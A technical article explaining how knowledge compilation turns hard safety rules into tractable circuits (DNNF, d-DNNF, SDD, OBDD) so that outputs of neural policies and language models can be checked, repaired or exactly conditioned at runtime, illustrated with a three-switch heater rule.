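# Compiling hard safety constraints into tractable circuits for guaranteed runtime enforcement

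## What enforcing a hard constraint at runtime requires

A hard constraint is a rule that every output of a system must satisfy, even when breaking it would improve performance. For example, a heating controller may have to keep the heater off while the vent is shut, and a language model that writes database queries may have to produce valid syntax every time. Engineers can write such a rule as a logical formula and use knowledge compilation, a family of methods from logic and artificial intelligence, to translate it ahead of time into a circuit or an automaton. They can then use this compiled form to answer questions about the rule in time proportional to the size of the compiled form. When attached to a learned model, it can check every output exactly while the system runs, or remove the forbidden outputs and rescale the probabilities of the others.

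The learned model is a *policy*, which gives a probability to each possible output or action. Many classifiers and controllers end in a layer that computes one score s for each yes-or-no variable and turns it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this a fully independent layer, because the probability of a complete output is the product of the separate probabilities. A language model instead gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at each step, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way, and neither this product nor the independent layer's includes any rule that the output must satisfy.

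### A rule with three variables

Take a controller with three switches: a heater H, a vent V and an alarm A. The heater may run only if the vent is open, and the vent may be open only if the alarm is armed. Propositional logic expresses such rules with variables that are true or false (1 or 0), joined by AND, OR and NOT. "If H then V" means the same as "not H, or V", so the two rules together read

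(¬H ∨ V) ∧ (¬V ∨ A)

where ¬ stands for NOT, ∨ for OR and ∧ for AND. A variable or its negation is a *literal*, an OR of literals is a *clause*, and a list of clauses that must all hold is a formula in *conjunctive normal form*, or CNF. Engineers lose nothing by working in CNF: as *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, explains, a standard transformation turns any propositional formula into CNF efficiently without changing whether it can be satisfied.

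A *satisfying assignment* assigns true or false to every variable so that the formula is true. Here, four of the eight possible outputs satisfy the rule. Written as digits in the order HVA, they are 000, 001, 011 and 111.

Suppose that for some sensor reading the policy assigns independent probabilities of 0.6 to the heater being on, 0.4 to the vent being open and 0.9 to the alarm being armed. The second column below shows the resulting probability of each combination of settings. The last column is explained later.

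| HVA | Policy's probability | Allowed? | Probability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.024 | yes | 0.04 |
| 001 | 0.216 | yes | 0.36 |
| 010 | 0.016 | no | 0 |
| 011 | 0.144 | yes | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.036 | no | 0 |
| 101 | 0.324 | no | 0 |
| 110 | 0.024 | no | 0 |
| 111 | 0.216 | yes | 0.36 |

The most probable output is 101, in which the heater runs with the vent shut. None of the three numbers looks odd by itself, but the forbidden outputs have a total probability of 0.4.

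### What a penalty in training changes

The usual remedy is to retrain the policy with a penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the policy breaks the rule more. This often helps a great deal. In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues had a network mark the edges of the shortest path between two points of a 4 × 4 grid. Without a penalty, it labelled 85.9% of the edges correctly, but only 7.0% of its complete outputs formed a valid path. A penalty based on the probability of breaking the rule (the semantic loss) raised the share of valid paths to 75.2%, and an output layer with the rule built in raised it to 100%. The networks were small, and a current model would presumably do better on a grid of this size, but even a perfect score on a test set would not guarantee that it follows the rule on the next input.

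The output layer is part of the problem. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) never gives exactly 0 or 1, so each of the eight outputs keeps some probability regardless of training. A penalty can reduce the probability of 101 from 0.324 to 0.0001, but never to zero. An operator could always take the most probable output instead of sampling, but that output would still have to satisfy the constraint, even on inputs the training never covered.

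A policy trained with a penalty may also exceed a safety limit when the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Suppose that exceeding the limit by a small amount ε adds gε to the reward and subtracts a penalty of ρε², where ρ is the penalty's weight. The best choice is then ε = g/(2ρ), which is above zero for every finite ρ. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, states more generally that smooth penalties such as this quadratic one typically need an infinite weight to match the constrained problem exactly. Some penalties with a kink at the limit are exact at a finite weight, under further conditions. In practice, large weights make the training signal noisier and can leave the policy overly cautious. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, for any risk above zero that the designer picks, a large enough finite penalty brings the optimal policy's risk below that level.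 This guarantee doesn't reduce the risk to zero, and it applies to the optimal policy, which training only approximates.

Many of these methods also constrain an average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which trains language models from human feedback with a fixed penalty, states that its objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". A policy can meet such a limit and still occasionally produce an unsafe output.

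*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches by training controllers for simulated machines against the same safety test. One version replaced any action that failed the test with a precomputed backup action. The other only received a penalty for failing, with a weight adjusted during training. On a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane, the penalised controller had a hard-violation rate of 35.4% at its best checkpoint and 59.35% at the end of training. The version with the override had no violations, by construction, but this result is only as reliable as the test, which predicts one step ahead from a simplified linear model of the drone. On a larger simulated drone, with a different learning algorithm, the penalised controller had no violations either. Penalties can therefore sometimes eliminate violations, but nobody can tell beforehand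 that they will.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. It assigns enforcement to an explicit layer that can check, restrict, repair or reject what the policy proposes. These operations require very different amounts of computation, because the layer may have to check one output, find an allowed output, or condition the whole distribution over outputs on the rule.

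### Checking an output

Checking is easy because the program only has to look for a true literal in each clause. For 101 it stops at the first clause because H is on, which makes ¬H false, and V is false too. The work grows linearly with the formula's length, and a computer checks thousands of clauses in far less time than a controller has between two actions.

A check alone blocks every forbidden output, which is enough for some systems, but it does not supply a replacement. The simplest design stores one safe output, such as 000, and uses it whenever the check fails. In the example, this raises the probability of 000, where the system does nothing, from 0.024 to 0.424, and lowers the probability that the heater runs from 0.6 to 0.216.

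Checking the constraint is also easy only for complete outputs. If a system has fixed H = 1 and left the other variables open, reading the clauses one by one is no longer enough to tell whether any allowed output is still possible.

### Finding an allowed output

Answering that question means searching for a satisfying assignment. The search has to be repeated at runtime because the situation keeps changing. For example, when the alarm is under repair, A is stuck at 0 and the only allowed output left is 000. A program can check every assignment of three variables, but a hundred variables have 2^100 assignments, about 10^30, which is too many to try.

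The general problem, called SAT, belongs to the class NP, which is roughly the set of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can verify quickly. For SAT, the evidence is a satisfying assignment, and the verification is the easy check just described. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every SAT formula would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The standard assumption is that no such method exists.

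This describes the worst case. Many formulas are easy to solve, including the heater rule. When no clause has more than two literals, a polynomial-time algorithm always finds a satisfying assignment or shows that none exists.

### Conditioning the distribution

An allowed output found by search may have little to do with what the policy learned. *Conditioning* on the rule keeps that learning. It gives every forbidden output probability zero and divides the probabilities of the allowed ones by their sum Z:

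P(y | rule) = P(y) / Z for each allowed output y.

In the example, Z = 0.024 + 0.216 + 0.144 + 0.216 = 0.6, and dividing by Z gives the last column of the table. The output 111 is still 1.5 times as probable as 011. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) treats this preservation of relative probabilities as what distinguishes proper conditioning from other ways of producing allowed outputs. Conditioning is also the smallest change that obeys the rule, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The conditioned distribution has a divergence of −log Z from the original, and every other distribution over allowed outputs has a larger one. After conditioning, the heater runs in 36% of cases, compared with 21.6% with the stored fallback.

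The hardest part is computing Z, which means adding up the probabilities of all satisfying assignments. This is called *weighted model counting*. If every variable has probability 1/2, Z is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, where n is the number of variables (4/8 for the heater rule), so any method that computes Z can also count satisfying assignments. Counting problems of this sort make up the class #P, pronounced "sharp P". Each corresponds to an NP problem, but involves counting the valid pieces of evidence instead of deciding whether any exist. Counting a formula's satisfying assignments is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class, and the weighted version is at least as hard.

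Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula also settles whether any exist, but counting can be much harder. For formulas with two literals per clause, finding a satisfying assignment is quick, but counting them all is #P-complete. A rule can therefore be easy to enforce when the system needs only some allowed output, but intractable when it needs the right probabilities.

### Sampling and solving on the spot

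*Rejection sampling* conditions the policy without computing Z. It draws outputs from the policy and checks each one until one passes. The accepted outputs follow the conditioned distribution exactly, but the running time is random, as Lipkin and colleagues note, with an expected 1/Z draws. For the heater that is 1.7 draws, so a more complex method is unnecessary.

Elsewhere Z can be tiny. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) puts the acceptance rate below 1% in many structured domains. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, was asked for test files for the SQLite database engine, 2 of 500 samples obeyed the required grammar. At that rate a valid file takes 250 draws on average, but it can take many more. The chance of having no valid file after k draws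 is (1 − Z)^k, which is about 1.8% for Z = 0.004 and k = 1,000. If the policy gives the allowed outputs zero probability, the loop never ends, and the rejections alone can't show whether this is the case or the draws were just unlucky. The waits are also longest on the inputs where the policy is least likely to satisfy the constraint.

A sampler can store the outputs it rejects and avoid drawing them again. For the heater, this limits it to four rejections, one for each forbidden output. With a hundred variables, there may be around 10^30 forbidden outputs, so the limit is too high to be useful.

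The other candidate is a SAT solver, a program that searches for a satisfying assignment by making guesses, working out their consequences and learning from dead ends. Solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with tens of thousands of variables or more. But *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best sequential solver solved 327 of 400 test formulas and left 73 unsolved, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. KIT (2026), the German university whose solver Mallob won the 2026 parallel track, reports that that year's sequential winner solved 276 formulas from a new set under the same time limit. Competition organisers look for challenging formulas, and most safety rules would be far easier. Even so, solvers give no useful guarantee, before a query arrives, of how long it will take. Run times can also differ between runs on the same formula.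 *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) found that run times for solvers based on randomised local search are long-tailed, meaning that very long runs are rare but not negligible.

A designer can add a deadline and a stored fallback so that the rule holds even if the solver doesn't finish in time. The designer can only measure afterwards how often the system uses the fallback. A solver also returns just one allowed output, without probabilities.

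### Paying once, offline

The rule usually stays the same from one decision to the next, while the policy's probabilities and the values fixed by the situation change. A controller that acts ten times a second queries the same formula 864,000 times a day, and a solver or sampler starts afresh each time. Knowledge compilation does the hard computation once, before deployment. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011; first published in a journal in 2002) describes an offline phase that translates the formula into a *target language* and an online phase that answers many queries in polynomial time, which spreads the translation time across the queries. If compiling takes C seconds, a query on the compiled form q seconds and a direct solution s seconds, compilation saves time overall after C/(s − q) queries.

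For safety, the saving is perhaps less important than the timing. Compilation may run too long or exhaust the memory, but it then fails before the system controls anything. If it succeeds, the engineers have a circuit of known size, which lets them bound the time of every later query.

CNF is unsuitable as the target language. Darwiche and Marquis require a target language to allow at least a fast test of whether the rule implies a given clause. For example, to test whether the heater rule guarantees that the heater is off or the alarm is armed (¬H ∨ A), we set H = 1 and A = 0 and look for an allowed output. There is none, so the guarantee holds. On a formula in CNF, this test is the same search problem as before. CNF is still suitable for people to write and read the rule in, but the rule has to be converted to another form for the machine to use.

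Compilation does not remove the difficulty either. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that no method can compile every formula into a polynomial-size structure on which this test is fast, unless complexity classes collapse in a way that theorists consider very unlikely. For some rules, a compiled form that makes the test fast is too large to build.

The simplest compiled form is a list of the allowed outputs. For the heater, the list has four rows, and one pass through it is enough to check an output, find one with A = 0, or compute Z for any probabilities the policy supplies. The list stays short for a longer chain of such rules, because only n + 1 outputs are allowed if each of n devices requires the next. But the single clause "at least one of these hundred valves is closed" forbids one output and allows 2^100 − 1, which is more than any computer can store. Circuits avoid this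 problem by storing only once the parts that many allowed outputs share, under conditions on their gates that keep the queries fast.

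## Circuit forms and the questions they answer quickly

The circuits used in knowledge compilation are all special cases of *negation normal form* (NNF), a network of AND and OR gates whose inputs are variables, negated variables, or the constants true and false. One gate can feed several others, so a shared part can be stored only once. The size of a circuit is its number of connections, or edges.

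One NNF circuit for the heater rule is

(V ∧ A ∧ (H ∨ ¬H)) ∨ (¬V ∧ ¬H ∧ (A ∨ ¬A))

The left half covers the outputs with the vent open, where the alarm must be armed and the heater may be on or off. The right half covers the outputs with the vent shut, where the heater must be off and the alarm may be armed or disarmed. The circuit has five gates and twelve edges. The parts H ∨ ¬H and A ∨ ¬A are always true, but some of the queries below give wrong answers without them.

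A program can check a complete output against any NNF circuit in one pass. It sets each input to 1 or 0 to match the output, evaluates the gates from the bottom up, and reads the result at the root. NNF alone supports few other fast queries, because every CNF formula is already an NNF circuit (an AND of ORs), so queries that are hard for CNF are also hard for NNF. Making more queries fast requires extra conditions on the gates. Darwiche and Marquis examined several such conditions one at a time and found that only decomposability makes any of the queries they considered fast on its own.

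### Decomposability and finding an allowed output

A circuit is *decomposable* if the inputs of every AND gate share no variables, and a decomposable NNF circuit is a DNNF. The left AND gate in the heater circuit meets this condition because its inputs are V, A and a part that contains only H. The CNF version of the rule is not decomposable, because both of its clauses contain V.

The difference matters once the situation fixes some of the variables. Suppose the heater is on (H = 1) and the alarm is under repair (A = 0). Each clause of the CNF has a solution by itself, the first with V = 1 and the second with V = 0, but no value of V satisfies both. A SAT solver spends its time searching for conflicts like this one. They can't arise in a decomposable circuit, because the inputs of an AND gate share no variables. An AND gate is therefore satisfiable exactly when all its inputs are, and an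 OR gate when at least one input is.

This gives a linear-time test. The program sets the inputs H and ¬A to 1, ¬H and A to 0, and both V and ¬V to 1 because V is not yet fixed. Both AND gates evaluate to 0, so the root does too, and no allowed output is left. If the situation fixes only A = 0, the right AND gate evaluates to 1 and an allowed output exists. To find one, the program walks down from the root, following one satisfiable input at each OR gate and every input at each AND gate. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues, 2018) calls the result a trace. Decomposability ensures that each variable occurs in it at most once, so it never contains both V and ¬V. Here the trace is ¬V, ¬H, ¬A, which is the output 000.

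Changing the arithmetic slightly lets the program answer related questions. For example, it can find the smallest number of variables that an allowed output sets to false, which Darwiche's *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models* lists as a linear-time operation on a DNNF. The program adds the counts at AND gates and takes the minimum at OR gates. If each input instead counts as 1 when it disagrees with the output the policy proposed and 0 otherwise, the same pass finds the closest allowed output. When the policy proposes 101, both halves of the heater circuit total 1, because the controller can either open the vent (111) or switch off the heater (001).

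Finding the most probable allowed output takes a similar pass that multiplies at AND gates and takes the maximum at OR gates. Suppose a new sensor reading raises the policy's probability of an open vent from 0.4 to 0.5, with the heater still at 0.6 and the alarm at 0.9. The left half gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the right half gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the most probable allowed output is 111. Without the rule, 111 would tie with the forbidden output 101.

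### Determinism and adding up probabilities

A maximum is unaffected if the circuit covers the same output twice, but a sum is not. The circuit

(V ∧ A) ∨ (¬V ∧ ¬H) ∨ (¬H ∧ A)

is decomposable and allows the same four outputs as before. Its three parts have probabilities 0.45, 0.20 and 0.36, which add up to 1.01. The third part only repeats 001 and 011, which the other two already cover.

A circuit is *deterministic* if at most one input of every OR gate can be true at a time, and a DNNF with this property is a d-DNNF. The original heater circuit qualifies, since one half requires V and the other ¬V. In such a circuit the probability of an OR gate is the sum of its inputs' probabilities. The probability of an AND gate is their product, because its inputs share no variables and the policy treats the variables as independent. One upward pass therefore gives

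- left half: 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.45
- right half: 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.20
- root: 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65

The value at the root is Z, the policy's total probability of obeying the rule. With the earlier reading of 0.4 for the vent, the same pass gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, which matches the sum over the table of all eight outputs. Only the numbers at the inputs changed between the two readings, and the circuit stayed the same. Dividing by Z = 0.65 conditions the policy on the rule:

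| HVA | Policy's probability | Probability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.27 | 0.415 |
| 011 | 0.18 | 0.277 |
| 001 | 0.18 | 0.277 |
| 000 | 0.02 | 0.031 |

A real controller would have too many allowed outputs for such a table, but it can sample from the conditioned distribution without one. After the upward pass, the program walks down from the root. At each OR gate it reaches, it picks one input with probability proportional to that input's value. At the root it takes the left half with probability 0.45/0.65 = 0.692. It then switches the heater on with probability 0.6, so 111 comes out with the correct probability, 0.692 × 0.6 = 0.415. Unlike rejection sampling, this never draws a forbidden output, so it never has to start again. *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (Ahmed, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same OR-gate probabilities to compute the entropy of the conditioned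 distribution, which measures how spread out the policy's probability is over the allowed outputs. This too takes time linear in the size of the circuit.

All of these figures assume independence. If the joint probability of the heater and vent settings under the policy were not the product of their separate probabilities, multiplying at the AND gates would give the wrong Z. The circuit would still correctly separate allowed outputs from forbidden ones.

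Exact counting on a DNNF without determinism is #P-complete, as hard as counting on the original formula. *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (2024) gives the first polynomial-time randomised method for estimating the number of allowed outputs to a chosen accuracy and confidence. The method only estimates unweighted counts, so a system that needs exact conditioned probabilities still needs a deterministic circuit.

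Determinism is also hard to recognise. A program can verify decomposability by checking which variables appear under each gate, but Amarilli and colleagues note that deciding whether even a single OR gate is deterministic is coNP-complete, roughly as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. Compilers usually avoid the problem by building *decision gates*, OR gates of the form (X ∧ …) ∨ (¬X ∧ …), which are deterministic by construction. The root of the heater circuit is a decision gate on V. A DNNF whose OR gates are all decision gates is a Decision-DNNF.

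### Smoothness and the probability of each variable

To count the allowed outputs, a program sets every input to 1 and runs the same pass of sums and products. For the heater circuit, this gives the correct count, 1 × 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 4. If an engineer deletes the two parts that are always true, the circuit shrinks to (V ∧ A) ∨ (¬V ∧ ¬H) and the count drops to 2. The first half no longer contains H, so the program counts 011 and 111 as one output, and it likewise counts 000 and 001 as one.

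A circuit is *smooth* if all inputs of an OR gate mention the same variables. The shortened circuit isn't smooth, but it still gives the correct Z here because the missing factor is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. It can, however, give wrong probabilities for individual switch settings after conditioning. A second pass, from the root down to the inputs, computes these probabilities for all variables together. It finds how fast the root's value changes with each input, using the same calculation (backpropagation) that is used to train neural networks. For the input H the rate is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Multiplying by the heater's own probability of 0.6 gives 0.27, and dividing by Z gives 0.415, the conditioned probability that the heater runs. The same calculation gives 0.692 for the vent and 0.969 for the alarm. The shortened circuit has no input H, so the calculation would give the heater a probability of 0.

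Darwiche introduced this two-pass method for counting. After both passes, a program can look up how many allowed outputs would remain if it fixed, released or flipped any one variable. If the count for a setting is zero, the rule now excludes that setting.

*On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) also notes that smoothness is necessary for these single-variable probabilities but easy to enforce, whereas decomposability and determinism are difficult to enforce. A program can add the missing parts mechanically, with terms such as H ∨ ¬H, and the circuit grows by at most a factor proportional to the number of variables. Darwiche describes this growth as quite minimal in practice.

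### A shared vtree and combining two rules

Engineers often write and compile rules separately and then want to enforce them together. Joining two DNNF circuits with an AND gate does not work, because the circuits usually share variables and the new gate is then not decomposable. Free binary decision diagrams test each variable at most once on any path but may use a different order on different paths. Amarilli and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard even to tell whether two of these diagrams have an allowed output in common.

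The remedy is to make both circuits divide the variables in the same way. A *vtree* is a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. A circuit follows a vtree if every AND gate has two inputs and, for some node of the tree, one input uses only variables from the node's left subtree and the other only variables from its right subtree. Such a circuit is *structured*. The heater circuit follows a vtree with V on the left and H and A on the right, once its three-input gates are split into two-input gates.

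Two circuits that follow the same vtree can be multiplied. At the top node, each is an OR of pairs, with a part p or q about the left variables and a part s or r about the right ones:

(p₁ ∧ s₁ ∨ p₂ ∧ s₂ ∨ …) ∧ (q₁ ∧ r₁ ∨ q₂ ∧ r₂ ∨ …) = OR over all i, j of (pᵢ ∧ qⱼ) ∧ (sᵢ ∧ rⱼ)

Each bracket on the right is the same problem on fewer variables, so the program repeats the step down the tree. It stores the result for each pair of gates so that it handles each pair only once, which keeps the new circuit no larger than roughly the product of the two original sizes.

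Suppose a maintenance team adds a rule that the alarm may be armed only while the vent is open. Under the same vtree, the rule is (V ∧ true) ∨ (¬V ∧ ¬A). Multiplying it with the heater circuit gives four combinations, two of which contain V ∧ ¬V and disappear. The other two give (V ∧ A) ∨ (¬V ∧ ¬H ∧ ¬A) before smoothing. The output 001 is now forbidden, and Z falls from 0.65 to 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47. Multiplying two circuits this way is safe, but multiplying many in a row can produce a circuit as large as the product of all their sizes.

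The best-known structured form is the *ordered binary decision diagram*, or OBDD, which tests the variables one at a time in a fixed order. Its vtree is a chain in which every left branch holds a single variable. The heater circuit is in effect an OBDD with the order V, H, A.

A *sentential decision diagram*, or SDD, allows any vtree and can therefore branch on several variables at once. For a vtree with H and V on the left and A on the right, the heater rule becomes

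(V ∧ A) ∨ ((¬V ∧ ¬H) ∧ true) ∨ ((¬V ∧ H) ∧ false)

The left-hand parts (V, ¬V ∧ ¬H, and ¬V ∧ H) are the *primes*, and exactly one of them is true for any setting of H and V. The parts they select (A, true, and false) are the *subs*. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) compares this arrangement to a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of several signals. The arrangement makes the circuit deterministic by construction and easy to negate, since a program only has to negate the subs and keep the primes.

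Negation lets engineers compare rules. A new rule is at least as strict as an old one if "new AND NOT old" has no satisfying assignment, and each step of that test takes polynomial time on SDDs that share a vtree. Structured d-DNNFs, which meet weaker requirements than SDDs, don't guarantee this. Vinall-Smeeth (2024) proved in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* that negating such a circuit can increase its size by more than any polynomial.

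The same structure can store probabilities as well as rules. A *probabilistic circuit* is a network of weighted sums and products that represents a distribution. Putting weights on the OR gates of an SDD turns it into a probabilistic SDD, or PSDD, which gives probability only to satisfying assignments. Writing 0.692 and 0.308 on the two branches at the root of the heater circuit, and the policy's probabilities on the choices below, gives a PSDD for the conditioned distribution. Vinall-Smeeth notes that PSDDs also support multiplication in polynomial time, so a policy whose variables depend on each other can still be conditioned exactly if it is a probabilistic circuit that follows the rule's vtree.

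The order of decisions also affects which questions are easy. A controller may want the vent setting that leaves the most probability on allowed outputs, with the other two switches summed out. The heater circuit branches on V at the root, so the controller only has to compare 0.45 with 0.20 to choose to open the vent. Darwiche explains that such questions take linear time on a Decision-DNNF when all decisions on the variables to be chosen come above those on the rest. If the controller wanted the best alarm setting instead, the best value of A could differ between the branches for V, and adding the two results would combine incompatible choices.

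### The map of forms

Darwiche and Marquis's 2002 map compares circuit forms by their size and by the questions that can be answered with them in polynomial time. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) describes it as still the standard reference. The table below gives the part of the map that matters most for enforcing rules, with an added row for the most probable output. The SDD column draws on later work because SDDs were introduced in 2011. For operations on two circuits, the SDD column assumes a shared vtree and the OBDD column assumes a shared variable order.

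| Question or operation | CNF | DNNF | d-DNNF | SDD | OBDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is any output allowed? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the rule imply a given clause? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Find the most probable allowed output | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is every output allowed? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Count allowed outputs or add up their probabilities | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
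| Are two rules equivalent? | no | no | open | yes | yes |
| Does one rule imply another? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fix some of the variables | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AND of two rules | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| OR of two rules | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Negate a rule | never | no | open | yes | yes |
| Remove any number of variables | no | yes | no | never | never |

"No" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, "never" that none exists even if P = NP, and "open" that the question was unresolved in the 2002 map. A fast randomised test for the equivalence of two d-DNNFs already existed at that time. The last row covers the removal of helper variables, which appear in a rule but are not part of the policy's output. Removing them keeps only the rule's constraints on the remaining variables, and DNNF is the only form in the table that always allows this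 in polynomial time.

Each extra condition on the gates makes some rules need a larger circuit. One form is *more succinct* than another if it can express everything the other can with at most a polynomial increase in size, but not the reverse. From most to least succinct, the order is DNNF, d-DNNF, SDD, OBDD. In 2002, Darwiche and Marquis could show that DNNF is more succinct than d-DNNF only by assuming that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, does not collapse. Later work removed that assumption. Amarilli and colleagues cite a function of n² variables that has a DNNF of size proportional to n² but for which every d-DNNF is exponentially large in n. The gap between d-DNNF and SDD has also been proved exponential.

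Bova (2016) established the last gap in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*. One function that shows it reads n switches, counts how many are on, and returns the setting of the switch with that number. An OBDD tests the switches one at a time, before the count is complete, so it needs exponentially many nodes to keep track of their settings. An SDD can use the possible counts as its primes, each combined with the setting of the relevant switch. Each of these cases is easy to check, and the whole diagram has size at most about n³.

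CNF does not fit into this order. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) proves, without relying on unproven assumptions, that some short CNF formulas have only exponentially large DNNFs. Conversely, the rule "an even number of these n pumps must be on" has an OBDD with about two nodes per pump, but needs 2^(n−1) clauses in CNF if the formula adds no helper variables.

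*The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) observes that most known forms with fast counting are special cases of d-DNNF. An exception is the extended affine decision tree, which can branch on whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. The paper shows that d-DNNFs cannot always match these trees in size, again assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

Researchers are still looking for forms between OBDD and d-DNNF. An OBDD has a unique smallest version for each variable order, so engineers can test whether two rules are equivalent by comparing their diagrams. An SDD also has a unique version for each vtree, but it can be exponentially larger than the smallest SDD for the rule, and combining two of these unique versions can cause another exponential increase. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces tree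 decision diagrams, which follow a vtree and support the same operations as OBDDs but are more succinct. Their unique version is also the smallest. A program can verify their form of determinism in polynomial time, which matters for a component that has to be trusted.

To choose a form, Darwiche and Marquis recommend listing the operations an application needs and then taking the most succinct form that supports them all. By that advice, a filter that only blocks a forbidden output and substitutes the nearest allowed one can use a DNNF. A system that conditions the policy's distribution needs a d-DNNF. If a system's operators add or compare rules after compilation, an SDD or OBDD is a better choice.

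### What bounded time means

An upward pass uses each edge once, whatever the input values. For the heater circuit, computing Z takes four multiplications and three additions for every sensor reading, so the engineers know the count before deployment. A circuit with a million edges needs about a million operations, and a second pass for the individual variables adds a similar number.

However, the bound is linear in the size of the circuit, not the rule. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit can be exponentially larger than the rule in the worst case, but they find that practical rules often have enough repeated structure to avoid this. Besides the number of operations, the running time depends on the processor and how fast it can fetch the circuit from memory.

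Rounding can also lead a system to conclude wrongly that no allowed output exists. A product of a thousand probabilities of 0.4 is about 10^(−398), which is too small for standard double-precision numbers, so the computer stores it as zero. The usual solution is to add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The plain true-or-false pass avoids this problem, so a cautious design would use it to decide whether an output is allowed.

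The standard way to evaluate a circuit is one node at a time, which makes poor use of a graphics processor (GPU) because GPUs are fast when they can do thousands of similar operations at once. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) showed that circuits can run well on GPUs, although some earlier researchers had concluded that they were too sparse and irregular. The KLay software groups the nodes into layers by their height above the inputs, adds pass-through nodes where an edge would skip a layer, and merges duplicate parts. Each layer then needs only two steps, which standard machine-learning libraries already run efficiently. The first collects the right values from the layer below, and the second adds or multiplies them in groups.

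The table gives the average measured time, in milliseconds, for one forward and one backward pass over a batch of 128 examples on a consumer GPU (an NVIDIA RTX 4090) and a desktop processor. The last column is the GPU time for the neural network that supplies the probabilities.

| Task | Nodes in the SDD | Node by node, CPU | KLay, CPU | KLay, GPU | Neural network, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
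| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 2,408 | 17.35 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Paths on a 4 × 4 grid | 6,610 | 46.12 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Labels in a hierarchy | 9,730 | 127.00 | 1.41 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| Paths on a 12 × 12 game map | 1,110,234 | 11,484.53 | 18.55 | 1.59 | 2.80 |

On the largest circuit, KLay was about 7,200 times as fast as the node-by-node method, and the circuit took less time than the neural network. The number of layers seems to matter more on a GPU than the number of nodes. The circuits for the label hierarchy and the game map both have 84 layers in KLay's format, and the map's circuit took only about 1.5 times as long despite having 44 times as many nodes. For small circuits, KLay was almost no faster on the GPU than on a CPU.

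These times are averages over batches, which suit training. A controller that handles one decision at a time needs the worst-case time for a single evaluation, which batch averages don't provide. Still, 1.59 milliseconds for a million-node circuit is well under the 100 milliseconds between actions in a system that acts ten times a second.

*DeepLog* (2026), a framework for combining neural networks with logic, uses KLay to evaluate its circuits. *DPNL* (2026) lists two further systems: Lobster, which compiles programs in the rule language Datalog for GPUs, and Dolphin, which runs the logical reasoning on the CPU and the probability calculations on the GPU.

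Memory remains a bottleneck. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) profiled six systems that combine neural networks with logical or probabilistic reasoning. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, reached 96.8% of the GPU's computing throughput, but the logic operations reached only 14.7% and used 70.3% of the memory bandwidth. In R²-Guard, which detects unsafe content with a language model and probabilistic circuits, reasoning took 62.7% of the running time.

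The proposed dedicated chip runs such workloads 12 to 50 times as fast as desktop and embedded GPUs while drawing 2.12 watts. Part of the gain comes from pruning the circuits while preserving accuracy on the tasks. This is reasonable for a classifier, but removing a single edge from a hard constraint's circuit could let a forbidden output pass. Engineers would have to exclude that circuit from pruning or prove that the pruned version still represents the same rule.

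## How a constraint is compiled and the result verified

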